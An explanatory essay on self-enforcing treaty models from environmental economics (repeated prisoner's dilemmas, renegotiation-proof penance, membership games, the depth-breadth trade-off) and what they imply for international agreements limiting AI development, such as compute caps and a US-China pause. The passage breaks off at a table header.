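# What self-enforcing environmental treaty models imply for limits on AI

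## What is a self-enforcing treaty, and what would AI restraint ask of states?

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Courts can enforce a contract between two firms, but no comparable authority stands above states. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett describes participation in a treaty as voluntary in two senses. No state has to negotiate, sign or ratify one, and a state that has ratified can still break its commitments, because no international police force can reliably make it keep them. It can also give notice and leave, which ends its obligations under the treaty.

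A study of environmental treaties by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, points out that the International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but nobody can force an accused state to appear or a losing state to bear its punishment. To change what states do, a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member finds it worthwhile to join and obey although no outside authority can compel it. Since the early 1990s economists have built mathematical models of such agreements, mostly for pollution, fisheries and the ozone layer.

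### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of these models build on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. For example, two countries might pollute the same air. Using numbers from an example in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), each cut in pollution costs the country that makes it 4 and is worth 3 to each country. The first figure in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

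| | B cuts | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A pollutes** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 3 by polluting. If B pollutes, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by polluting. So A pollutes either way, B reasons the same way, and each gets 0 when both could have had 2. Talking beforehand does not help by itself, because a promise does not change the payoffs. Unlike firms, states have no court that can fine them for polluting. If a court could fine each polluter 2, polluting would bring 1 if the other side cuts and −2 if it pollutes, so cutting would be the better choice in both cases.

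Many international problems are easier to solve than this. When every state wants to do what the others are doing, as with a common technical standard, an agreement holds without any threat. Economists call these situations coordination games, and Barrett warns against treating the success of agreements in them as evidence about prisoner's dilemmas.

With more than two countries, the dilemma becomes a problem of supplying a public good, such as a stable climate, which nobody can be stopped from enjoying even if they didn't help provide it. Let *z* be the number of countries that cut. With the same numbers as before, a country that pollutes gets 3*z* and a country that cuts gets 3*z* − 4. If five countries all cut, each gets 11. If one of them stops, it gets 12 and the other four drop to 8. The four lose 12 in total, but the country that stops considers only its own gain of 1. Barrett writes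 the general case as *bz* for a country that pollutes and *dz* − *c* for one that cuts, with *c* larger than *d*, so no country would cut for its own benefit alone.

### Repetition and the discount factor

States play this game year after year, so a state that cheats today can expect the others to remember. The simplest strategy that responds to past cheating is what game theorists call the grim strategy, in which every country cuts until one cheats, and then no country ever cuts again.

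Whether the threat works depends on how much a state cares about the future. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. In the two-country table, a state that always cuts earns 2 now, 2δ next period, 2δ² in the period after that and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A state that cheats earns 3 now and 0 ever after. Cutting is at least as good as cheating when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ is at least 1/3. The FAO study gives the general rule:

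δ ≥ (payoff from cheating − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cheating − payoff once cooperation has collapsed)

A threshold of 1/3 is easy to meet. It corresponds to an interest rate of 200 percent per period, so if a period is a year, only an extremely impatient government would cheat. But a period is the time that the other states need to notice a violation and respond. If that takes many years, the distant punishment does little to deter cheating.

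The same rule gives an even lower threshold of 1/12 for the five-country game. This can't be right, because it implies that a treaty among 200 states should be no harder to sustain than one between two. It follows from a general result, the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than a general breakdown. Barrett objects that a game played once cannot explain why countries ever cooperate, and that repeating it forever leaves their occasional failures to cooperate unexplained. Barrett's solution is to doubt that countries would carry out the threat of permanent collapse, since it would hurt the punishers too, and after a violation they would all rather renegotiate and start again.

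### Free riding and non-compliance

"Cheating" has so far covered two different acts. Free riding is staying outside a treaty, or leaving it, while enjoying what its members provide. Non-compliance is breaking a treaty's obligations while remaining a member. Customary international law obliges states to comply with treaties they have joined, but it does not oblige them to join. Canada took advantage of this difference in 2011, when it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, after finding its obligations costly to meet (Harstad 2024, *On International Cooperation*).

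Barrett thinks free riding is harder to prevent than cheating. A cheating member can do no worse than behave as if it had left, so a threat strong and believable enough to stop states from leaving will also stop them from cheating, without further enforcement. Harstad thinks compliance may well be the harder problem. When a state openly stays out, the members respond by doing less from the start, but a state that joins and then cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they find out.

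Much of this disagreement depends on whether states can observe each other's actions. Barrett's model assumes that every country's actions are public, which is a fair approximation for some kinds of pollution. Harstad's point is stronger when members can hide what they do, and an AI laboratory is easier to hide than a national economy's emissions.

### What AI restraint could mean

AI restraint here means that a state holds back AI development or use it would otherwise pursue. Proposals differ widely in what states would hold back.

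One proposed limit is a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. So that compliance can be checked, it would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a compute cap alone slows progress but doesn't stop it, because better data and algorithms let developers get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues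 would therefore restrict some kinds of research as well.

A pause goes further. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises this "Plan A", the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, halt frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of the best human experts, and resume five years later. During the halt, inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

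One of the more modest limits would be a ban on a single military use of AI. According to the US Treasury Secretary, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). As a prohibition, this would bar AI systems from making such decisions alone.

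Gan gives the pause much the same structure as the pollution table. A country that holds back alone is exposed to its rival, and both gain if both hold back, but each is still tempted to advance in secret. No court could remove that temptation, because neither the United States nor China would have to accept a judgment from the International Court of Justice. Each can also veto any measure against itself in the UN Security Council. Finke, who assumes an agreement among the NATO states and China, expects material penalties to matter little between great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Some researchers have proposed a technical substitute for an enforcer, in which the signatories hold keys that can shut down one another's AI infrastructure, but Finke does not assume that such a system will exist.

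### Depth and breadth

A treaty's depth is how far it moves each member from what that member would do without it. A compute cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and a rule about humans in military decisions would both restrain AI, but they differ greatly in depth.

The definition comes from a debate about why states comply with treaties. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that punishment is largely irrelevant, because states mostly keep their treaties and few treaties contain any explicit punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states comply because most treaties require little that their members would not have done anyway. In their model, two countries promise each other lower tariffs. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of a two-period suspension can sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent.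 A cut of about 37 percent requires the threat of permanent suspension, and no threat of suspension can sustain a deeper cut. Deeper agreements need harsher punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

A treaty's depth is hard to measure because it compares what states do with what they would have done without the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol was deep for Canada, which left because of the cost of meeting it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett calculates that the benefits of a ban were so large that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had followed, so the treaty is shallower for those countries than a complete phase-out suggests. The cap on AI training compute proposed by Scher and colleagues is clearly deep. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B,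 both released in 2025, took roughly four and five times as much training compute, respectively, as the cap would allow. The depth of the military rule is harder to judge, because it has none if both armed forces meant to keep humans involved anyway.

A treaty's breadth is the number of states it binds, counting only those that matter to the problem. The Paris Agreement of 2015, under which nearly every country has pledged to limit its emissions, is about as broad as a treaty can be. For AI, which states matter depends on who could build the systems in question. A two-power agreement, with only the United States and China as members, covers the two leading developers, and whether that makes it broad depends on how far behind everybody else is. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.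 A pause by both countries, with nobody enforcing it elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They conclude that a halt must eventually cover every country, and that the United States and China together could bring in most of the others.

### From pollution to AI

The pessimism about treaties that are both deep and broad goes back to *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), which presents two models. In one, the number of signatories and the terms of the treaty are settled together. In the other, countries meet repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can improve little on what they would have done without it.

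Negotiators have since come to speak of a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces this trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy, and finds that for many problems the trade-off disappears when members may adopt different policies.

People who design AI agreements have started to borrow from this literature. Gan asks whether the terms of a pause would make joining and complying worthwhile for each side, as Barrett asked of environmental treaties. Finke compares AI development to nuclear and biological weapons because it could cause human extinction, and to environmental problems because limiting it means forgoing income, which makes rules unpopular. But AI may not resemble pollution closely enough for the same models to apply.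 States do not usually fear that a rival's pollution will give it a lasting military advantage, as they might with AI. Two-member treaties are also among the more likely kinds for AI, though they would be unusual for climate, and Barrett sees a "huge qualitative difference" between prisoner's dilemmas with two players and those with three. Whether the limits that these models predict for the depth of pollution agreements also hold for AI is therefore an open question, and the answer may differ between an agreement limited to the United States and China and one that includes all states.

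## Why must a treaty's punishments survive renegotiation?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, states cut pollution because they fear what the others will do if they stop. But a state has no reason to comply if it expects the treaty's members to drop the punishment when the time comes to impose it. Since the 1980s, game theorists have had a test for such threats, called renegotiation-proofness, and one of the two main families of environmental treaty models depends on it.

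### What the folk theorem leaves unexplained

The folk theorem sets no limit on the number of patient players who can cooperate. Suppose 200 countries face the same payoffs as before. When all of them cut, each gets 596. A country that stops cutting gains 1 for one period and then loses 596 in every later period, so it complies as long as its discount factor is at least 1/597.

The theorem does not explain why states often fail to cooperate, but it does allow for failure. If every other country will pollute forever, each country does best by polluting too, so permanent pollution is also a stable outcome of the repeated game. Barrett concludes that the theory allows too many outcomes to yield sharp predictions.

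If players can negotiate their way to a good outcome before a game starts, they can also negotiate after somebody has cheated, and they may then agree to skip the punishment (Farrell and Maskin, 1989, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*). So we can't assume that diplomats will choose a good outcome over a bad one just because they meet and talk. That assumption would lead us to expect full cooperation everywhere.

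### Why nobody would carry out the grim threat

In the two-country pollution game, each country gets 2 if both cut and 0 if both pollute. If only one cuts, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. Suppose both follow the grim strategy and country A pollutes once. Both then pollute in every later period and get 0 each time. Neither can do better by cutting alone, because it would get −1 while the other polluted. The threat is therefore credible in the limited sense that no single country would ever gain by departing from the strategy, even after a violation. Game theorists call such a strategy subgame-perfect.

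But the two countries can also agree to start cutting again together, which gives each of them 2 per period instead of 0. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, describe how one player might propose to overlook the violation "just this once". B would only hurt itself by refusing. Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, add that the violator can make this offer honestly, since everyone gains by skipping the punishment.

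If A expects to be forgiven, cheating brings it 3 now and 2 in every later period, compared with 2 in every period if it complies. A would then cheat however patient it was, and so would B. The threat of punishment therefore deters neither, and rational governments would not sign a treaty that depended on it.

Barrett also finds the grim strategy arbitrary. It lets countries start cooperating in the first period but not after a violation, even though the violation doesn't change the costs and benefits that made cooperation worthwhile. A shorter punishment has the same flaw. If both countries suspend a treaty for two periods, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, both still lose and would rather call off the suspension.

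### How penance gives the punisher a reason to punish

To survive renegotiation, a punishment has to hurt the violator without hurting the country that imposes it. Penance does this by requiring A, after it has polluted once, to cut in the next period while B pollutes. Both then cut again. In the penance period, A gets −1 and B gets 3. If B forgave A, it would get only 2, so B turns down any offer to start afresh.

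We still need to check whether A would rather cheat and take the punishment. If A complies, it gets 2 in every period. If it cheats and then does penance, it gets 3, then −1, then 2 in every later period. Cheating therefore gains A 1 now and loses it 3 in the next period, so it isn't worth doing if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

A might also cheat and then refuse to do penance, in which case B keeps polluting until A has cut alone for one period. If A refuses once, it gets 0 instead of −1 in that period, but it does penance in the next and gets −1 instead of 2. A again gains 1 and loses 3 one period later, so it does not benefit from refusing when δ is at least 1/3. Longer refusals need no separate check because, as Takashima (2021) notes in *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions*, a player who discounts the future and cannot gain from a one-period departure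 cannot gain from a longer one.

The grim strategy had the same threshold of 1/3, so in this game the possibility of renegotiation doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain, even though it rules out the harshest threat. At δ = 1/3, a violator's loss during penance cancels its later gains (−1 + 2/3 + 2/9 + … = 0). This is as bad for the violator as a permanent collapse, but the punisher does better than it would under normal cooperation.

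Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no cooperation would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986). He proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome the folk theorem allows, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. A review of the published version (1989) called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction and confirmed that cooperation survives for the same discount factors as it does without renegotiation.

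Penance is demanding for the violator, which has to keep its promises while the other side openly breaks them. Under a cap on AI training compute, for example, the violator would have to stay below the cap while its rival exceeded it.

A violator might instead offer to pay to avoid punishment. A would gain 3 from being forgiven and B would lose only 1, so any payment between 1 and 3 would leave both better off than penance. The payment then acts as a fine. A gains 1 by cheating and, with δ = 0.5, values next period's fine at half its size, so the fine must be at least 2 to deter cheating. If A could bargain it down to 1.5, it would gain by cheating. However, Mohr (2014), in *Three Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, describes a proof by Baliga and Evans that when players can pay one another, agreements enforced by fines can survive renegotiation.

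### Grim, tit-for-tat and Getting-Even

The best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, in which a country starts by cutting and then does whatever the other country did in the previous period. Unlike the grim strategy, tit-for-tat forgives, but it fails even the weaker test that the grim strategy passes, because after a violation a single country would want to depart from it. If both countries follow tit-for-tat and A violates once, B pollutes in the next period, A pollutes in the period after that, and so on forever. Each country then alternates between 3 and −1, an average of 1, when it could have 2. B would do better to forgive A at once whenever δ is above 1/3.

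Barrett's alternative is a similar strategy called Getting-Even, a name Barrett takes from the game theorist Roger Myerson. A country that follows it cuts unless it has polluted less often than the other country. After A pollutes, B has polluted less often, so B pollutes while A cuts as penance. Their counts are then equal, and both cut again.

The table shows what happens under each strategy when A pollutes in period 1 and both countries follow the strategy afterwards.

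| Strategy | A's payoffs, periods 1 to 4 | B's payoffs, periods 1 to 4 | Would both gain if B forgave A after period 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 3, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, −1, 3, −1 | −1, 3, −1, 3 | Yes, if δ is above 1/3 |
| Getting-Even | 3, −1, 2, 2 | −1, 3, 2, 2 | No, B would lose 1 |

Getting-Even also fits the punishment to the size of the violation, because it is based on a running count of violations, while tit-for-tat depends only on the previous period. Suppose A pollutes for 20 periods while B keeps cutting pollution, and then A stops. B would then pollute for one period under tit-for-tat and for 20 under Getting-Even.

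### The weak and the strong test

An agreement of this kind specifies the path its members will follow after every possible history, including after violations. Farrell and Maskin call it weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and its members never all prefer another of its paths to the one they are on. The grim strategy fails because it contains two paths, cutting forever and polluting forever, and both countries prefer the first. Getting-Even passes because, when A owes penance, A would like to return to normal cooperation but B would not.

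The test is weak because it compares an agreement only with itself. Two countries that always pollute, whatever happens, pass it because their "agreement" contains only one path. Farrell and Maskin also define a stronger test, under which an agreement is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and its members would never all prefer to switch to another agreement that passes the weak test. Permanent pollution fails because both countries would rather have Getting-Even. Mutual cutting backed by penance passes when δ is close to 1, because even in the penance period no outcome would give both B more than 3 and A more than −1.

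Farrell and Maskin show that in some games no agreement can pass the strong test, for example when two firms compete by undercutting each other's prices. They also suspect that the test is too strict, because an agreement can fail it when its members prefer a rival agreement that would not be credible either. Most treaty models that use repeated games use the weak test instead. Takashima points out that this assumes renegotiating states consider only returning to the original treaty, not writing a different one.

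Outside the prisoner's dilemma, even the weak test can rule out many ways of dividing the gains. In the price-cutting example, two patient firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets almost a third of it. If they could not renegotiate, they could sustain far more unequal shares. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found an error in the proof of the general theorem behind such results and repaired the proof under slightly stronger conditions. The two-country example does not depend on that theorem, because the arithmetic above verifies it directly.

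### Would states really renegotiate?

The argument assumes that governments will cancel any punishment that hurts them all. One objection is that a treaty may keep some authority after a violation. Farrell and Maskin describe a theory by Geir Asheim in which either side can insist at any time on returning to the original terms. Suppose A cheats and B offers to forgive it. If A accepts, B could pollute while A cuts, and avoid punishment by insisting on the original terms. A therefore has reason to distrust the offer, so the original punishment goes ahead although both sides dislike it. Ramey and Watson (1999), in *Conditioning Institutions and Renegotiation*, likewise argue that social conventions can limit what people in a long-term relationship renegotiate, which helps them cooperate.

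People may also punish out of anger. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) tested this in a laboratory, where pairs of participants set prices as rival firms over two periods. In the first period, each earned 60 if both charged a high price, but one could get 114 by undercutting the other. In the second, each could earn 120 if both chose the high price and only 30 if both chose the low one. A threat to choose the low price in the second period could therefore deter cheating in the first, as long as the participants believed it. The theory predicted that if they could talk between the periods, they would always settle on 120, so the threat would lose its force and cooperation in the first period would disappear.

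Cooperation in the experiment was highest when participants could talk between the periods. They often tried to avoid punishing, so the financial punishments were weaker than in any other version with communication. But those who had been cheated also scolded the cheaters, "with high frequency and great enthusiasm". The experiment therefore supports the assumption that people renegotiate, but counts against the prediction that cooperation then collapses, because scolding gave participants a second punishment they could use with almost no loss to themselves. A scolding probably matters more to somebody playing for small sums in a laboratory than to a government that stands to gain a lot by cheating. Helland and Hovi tested Barrett's model for larger groups and found very little support for two of its central predictions, which also suggests that real people don't reason quite as the theory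 assumes.

Governments that care about their reputation have a further reason to punish, since a state that forgives one violation may invite others. Violators can also damage their own reputations. Barrett accepts that a state that breaks a treaty may find it harder to enter later agreements, and that this is a real punishment even though no treaty specifies it. Members don't have to vote for this punishment or give anything up to impose it, so they can't easily cancel it.

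Barrett answers the broader objection by arguing that diplomats who can write a treaty can also rewrite it. Anyone who expects governments to find the best available deal when they sign should expect them to be able to do so after a violation too. States can meet openly and amend a treaty whenever they like. Barrett finds it less convincing to assume that illegal cartels can renegotiate, since their members may be unable to negotiate openly. Mohr reports a related argument by the economist Barbara McCutcheon that American antitrust law may help firms fix prices. The law makes it risky for them to meet again after one of them has cheated, so they carry out the punishment instead of negotiating to avoid it.

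I find the reply persuasive as a reason to design treaties cautiously, though it does not prove that states always forgive.

A treaty that relies on the grim strategy works only if governments are too angry or too stubborn to renegotiate. Between two countries, penance deters cheating at the same discount factor whether or not they renegotiate. With three or more countries, this protection against renegotiation has a drawback, because the punishers also lose the benefit of one another's cuts.

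## How do the models arrive at deep treaties with few members or shallow ones with many?

Suppose a third country, C, joins A and B in the pollution game. As before, each cut costs the country that makes it 4 and is worth 3 to every country, so if all three cut, each gets 3 × 3 − 4 = 5. If A pollutes once, Penance requires A to cut alone in the next period while B and C pollute, which gives B and C 3 each. If they forgave A and all three cut, each would get 5. All three would therefore rather cancel the punishment, so the threat of it doesn't deter A from cheating.

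The penance would be harsh enough to deter A, which would gain 1 by cheating and lose 6 in the next period. But B and C would now lose by punishing A. In the two-country game, B saved 4 by not cutting and gave up a benefit of 3 from its own cut. With three countries, each punisher still saves 4 but gives up the benefit of two cuts, its own and the other punisher's, which is 6.

### The limit on full cooperation

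Barrett turns this comparison into a general rule for *N* countries, where a country that pollutes gets *bz* and a country that cuts gets *dz* − *c*. During penance only the violator cuts, so each punisher gets *b*. If the punishers forgive, all *N* countries cut and each gets *dN* − *c*. Everyone cuts again from the following period in either case, so only this one period matters to the choice. Punishing is at least as good as forgiving when *b* ≥ *dN* − *c*, which means that

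*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*

This rule does not include the discount factor. Patience makes a violator fear penance more, but it doesn't make the punishers more willing to impose it. The rule, unlike the folk theorem, therefore limits the number of countries however patient they are.

With only two countries, the threat to punish cheating is always credible. The punisher chooses between polluting and cutting emissions while the other country cuts, which is the same choice a would-be cheater faces. In a prisoner's dilemma, polluting is always the better option for the country choosing, so the punisher will carry out the threat. A two-power agreement therefore needs separate treatment.

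Without a treaty every country gets 0, so each member gains *dN* − *c* from full cooperation. The original inequality limits this gain to *b*, the benefit a polluter gets from one other country's cut. If members gain more than that from the treaty, they will not suspend it even for one period.

Having fewer countries punish a violator does not raise the limit under Barrett's requirement that the other countries should not prefer forgiveness, either individually or, if they can pay each other, in total. In the three-country game, suppose only B pollutes during A's penance while C keeps cutting. B gets 6, which is better than the 5 it would get by forgiving A, but C gets only 2 and wants to forgive. B could compensate C, but together they get 8 by punishing and 10 by forgiving. Under the weak test, B's refusal to forgive would be enough to sustain this punishment, and later models use punishments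 like this to build larger treaties.

### Cooperation where it is least needed

Barrett works out the limit for three sets of numbers. The last column adds what each country gains when that many countries cut.

| Value of a cut to a polluter (*b*) | Value of a cut to a country that cuts (*d*) | Cost of a cut (*c*) | Largest number that can fully cooperate | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
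| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 1 |

In the second case, a cut is worth more to countries that also cut. Six countries would get 8 each if they all cut, but punishers would get only 2 each while punishing a violator, so they would forgive it and the treaty would fail.

In the third case, all 150 countries cooperate, which was roughly the whole world in the 1980s, but each gives up 149 for a total benefit of 150. Full cooperation survives because this net gain is so small that the countries punishing a cheater lose nothing by suspending cooperation for a period. The treaty also needs extremely patient members. A country that cheats gains 148 at once and loses 149 in the next period, so δ must be at least 148/149, or about 0.993. Barrett avoids this difficulty by assuming that countries hardly discount the future.

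A higher cost *c* reduces what countries gain from cooperating but raises the number that can cooperate, while a higher benefit *d* does the opposite. Barrett concludes that all the world's countries can fully cooperate only when the total gains are small.

In a laboratory experiment, Helland and Hovi found little support for two predictions that follow from this rule. One is that making cuts more expensive brings more countries into the treaty. Most people would expect the reverse, and the prediction oddly implies that trade in emission permits would shrink the treaty, because it lets countries reduce pollution more cheaply. The other prediction is that the number of cooperating countries does not depend on how many countries there are.

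The Montreal Protocol, Barrett's example of a broad treaty with small gains, fits the rule only loosely. In the formula, the gains are small when a cut costs a country nearly as much as it benefits all countries together. But the industrial countries would have cut on their own, because a cut cost each of them less than the benefit it would get itself, so they were not in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation may be easy in both situations, but the inequality explains it only when the cost is close to the total benefit.

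### Deciding whether to sign

The second kind of model, the membership game, leads to the same pessimistic conclusion even though no country cheats. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to cut emissions, and finally each outsider decides for itself. Barrett assumes that signatories always keep their word, to see whether free riding alone can make a treaty fail.

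With five countries and the original numbers, *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, outsiders always pollute. A single signatory would pollute too, because cutting alone brings it −1. Two or more signatories do better by cutting.

| Number of signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

With two signatories, neither wants to leave, because the other would then stop cutting and both would get 0. None of the three outsiders wants to join, because it would get 5 instead of 6. In any larger treaty, a member gains by leaving. It goes from 11 to 12 if it leaves a treaty of five, from 8 to 9 if it leaves a treaty of four, and from 5 to 6 if it leaves a treaty of three. So two countries sign and get 2 each, and the other three stay out and get 6 each. The total is 22, compared with 55 if all five cut.

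A treaty is internally stable if no member wants to leave and externally stable if no outsider wants to join, as a column on the economics site VoxEU explains. Economists took this way of finding a treaty's size from the study of price-fixing cartels, where a firm can also profit by staying outside.

The five countries might try to save full cooperation by agreeing that if anyone leaves, everyone stops cutting. Each country would then get 11 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it would stay. But if one left anyway, the other four would get 8 each by continuing and 0 by stopping, so they would continue. The threat fails for the same reason as the grim strategy. Many treaties have a minimum participation clause, under which they take effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified them. A clause requiring all five to ratify would fail in the same way, because four countries could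 agree on a treaty without it. Most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires, so Barrett thinks these clauses mainly help countries coordinate and do little to stop free riding.

In general, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, which is how many cuts it takes for a country's benefit to exceed the cost of its own cut. All *N* countries sign only if *N* ≤ (*d* + *c*)/*d*. When *b* = *d*, this is the same limit as in the repeated game, so assuming perfect compliance adds no cooperation.

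The model doesn't determine which countries will sign. Each country would like to be one of the three outsiders, but an outsider does better by joining if too few countries have signed. If the countries decide one after another, the first three stay out and leave the last two to sign.

The inverse link between gains and membership is easiest to see when only the cost of a cut changes. Suppose there are 150 countries and a cut is worth 1 to each of them. The table shows the treaty that forms at each cost and how much of the possible gain it achieves, including benefits to outsiders.

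| Cost of a cut | Members of the treaty | Gain to each country if all 150 cut | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 150 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 101 | 50 | 67% |
| 50 | 51 | 100 | 34% |
| 10 | 11 | 140 | 7% |
| 2 | 3 | 148 | 2% |

In every row, each member gains 1, and almost all the rest of the gain goes to outsiders. When a cut costs 2, each country would gain 148 from full cooperation, but only three sign.

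### Why many models stop at three members

In the models so far, countries either cut fully or not at all. In many models, they choose how much to cut. The benefits grow in proportion to the total cut, while a country's costs grow with the square of its own cut, so each further unit costs more than the last.

Suppose each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts *q* units pays *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, since cutting more would cost it more than it gains. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so each of *s* members cuts *s* units. With ten countries and no treaty, each gets a net benefit of 9.5. The next table shows what happens if some of them sign.

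| Members | Units each member cuts | Each member gets | A member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A treaty of three just holds, because a member gets the same whether it stays or leaves. A treaty of four does not.

We can find the limit exactly. A country that leaves a treaty of *s* members goes back to cutting 1 unit, which saves it (*s*² − 1)/2 in costs. Its own smaller cut loses it a benefit of *s* − 1. The remaining *s* − 1 members now have one partner fewer, so each of them cuts one unit less, which costs the leaver another *s* − 1. Staying is at least as good when

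(*s*² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(*s* − 1)

Dividing both sides by *s* − 1 gives (*s* + 1)/2 ≤ 2, so *s* can be at most 3. As a treaty grows, the savings from leaving rise with the square of the number of members, while the losses rise only in proportion to the number of members.

The limit of three members doesn't depend on the number of countries or the value of a unit. With ten countries, each of the three members cuts three times as much as it would alone, and the treaty achieves about 12 percent of what full cooperation would add. With 200 countries, a three-member treaty achieves about 0.03 percent.

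The repeated game has the same result. If one of three members does penance by cutting 3 units while the other two, the punishers, cut only 1 each, each punisher gets 11.5, the same as under normal cooperation. In a treaty of four, each punisher would get 12.5 by punishing but 14 by forgiving. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* confirms that penance can sustain groups of two or three when δ is at least 1/2.

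Recent work by other economists finds the same limit. Harstad attributes it to a trade-off each country faces. A country that joins has to do more than it would as a free rider, but if it stays out, the members ignore the harm to it when they decide how much to pollute. *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) finds that a climate club has at most three members if countries cannot pay one another to take part. That number depends on the shape of the cost and benefit curves, however. With the straight-line costs and benefits of the earlier examples, the limit could be anything from 2 to 150.

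### How shallowness can attract more members

These treaties are small partly because their members do whatever is best for them as a group. The larger the group, the more each member has to do, and the more it can save by leaving. Finus (2004) concludes in a survey of the field that less ambitious targets can sometimes achieve more, because they attract more members and improve compliance, which Harstad phrases as "modesty may pay".

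In the ten-country example, suppose the members agree to count only 30 percent of the benefit that their cuts bring to the group, so that *s* members cut 0.3*s* units each. If all ten join, each cuts 3 units, as much as the members of the three-country treaty did, and gets 25.5. If one left, the other nine would cut only 2.7 units each and the leaver would get 24.8, so nobody leaves. Every country does better than under the smaller treaty, which gave members 11.5 and outsiders 15.5. The ten countries would get 50 each if they each cut 10 units, but the treaty survives only if they don't aim for that.

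Barrett, in *Consensus Treaties* (2002), applies a similar idea to agreements that have to survive renegotiation. A consensus treaty includes every country and requires as much of them as it can without losing any. Barrett shows that countries often do better with such a treaty than with a deeper one that only a few join.

If costs and benefits are linear, requiring less from everyone does not make countries more willing to punish a violator. In the example with five countries, a full cut costs the country making it 4 and is worth 3 to each of the five. When the treaty requires full cuts, each of the other four countries gets 11 by forgiving a violator and 3 by punishing it. If the treaty requires only half a cut, and the violator also makes half a cut as penance, these payoffs fall to 5.5 and 1.5. Forgiving is still better because both payoffs have halved.

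Barrett's solution, as Mohr describes it, is to lower the normal obligation but make a violator cut at the full, optimal level during its penance. Suppose each of the five countries normally makes a quarter of a full cut and gets 2.75. If A cheats, it has to make a full cut while the others make none and get 3 each, so they have no reason to forgive A. Shallowness helps because it lowers the payoff from normal cooperation without lowering the punishers' payoff during the punishment.

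If all five countries make a quarter of a full cut, they gain 13.75 in total, less than the 22 they would gain if two of them made full cuts and three stayed out. But the penance is far harsher than it needs to be, since A gains 0.25 by cheating and then loses 3.75. With a milder penance, the normal obligation can be much higher.

Suppose each country normally makes 0.7 of a full cut and gets 7.7. If A cheats, it makes a full cut in the next period while the others drop to 0.6. Each of the others then gets 3 × (1 + 4 × 0.6) − 4 × 0.6 = 7.8, slightly more than the 7.7 it would get by forgiving A. A gets 6.2, so it gains 0.7 by cheating and loses 1.5 one period later. If A refused to make the full cut for a period, it would gain 1 and again lose 1.5 a period later, so the treaty holds if δ is at least 2/3.

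| Agreement among the five countries | Size of each member's cut | Gain to each country | Total gain |
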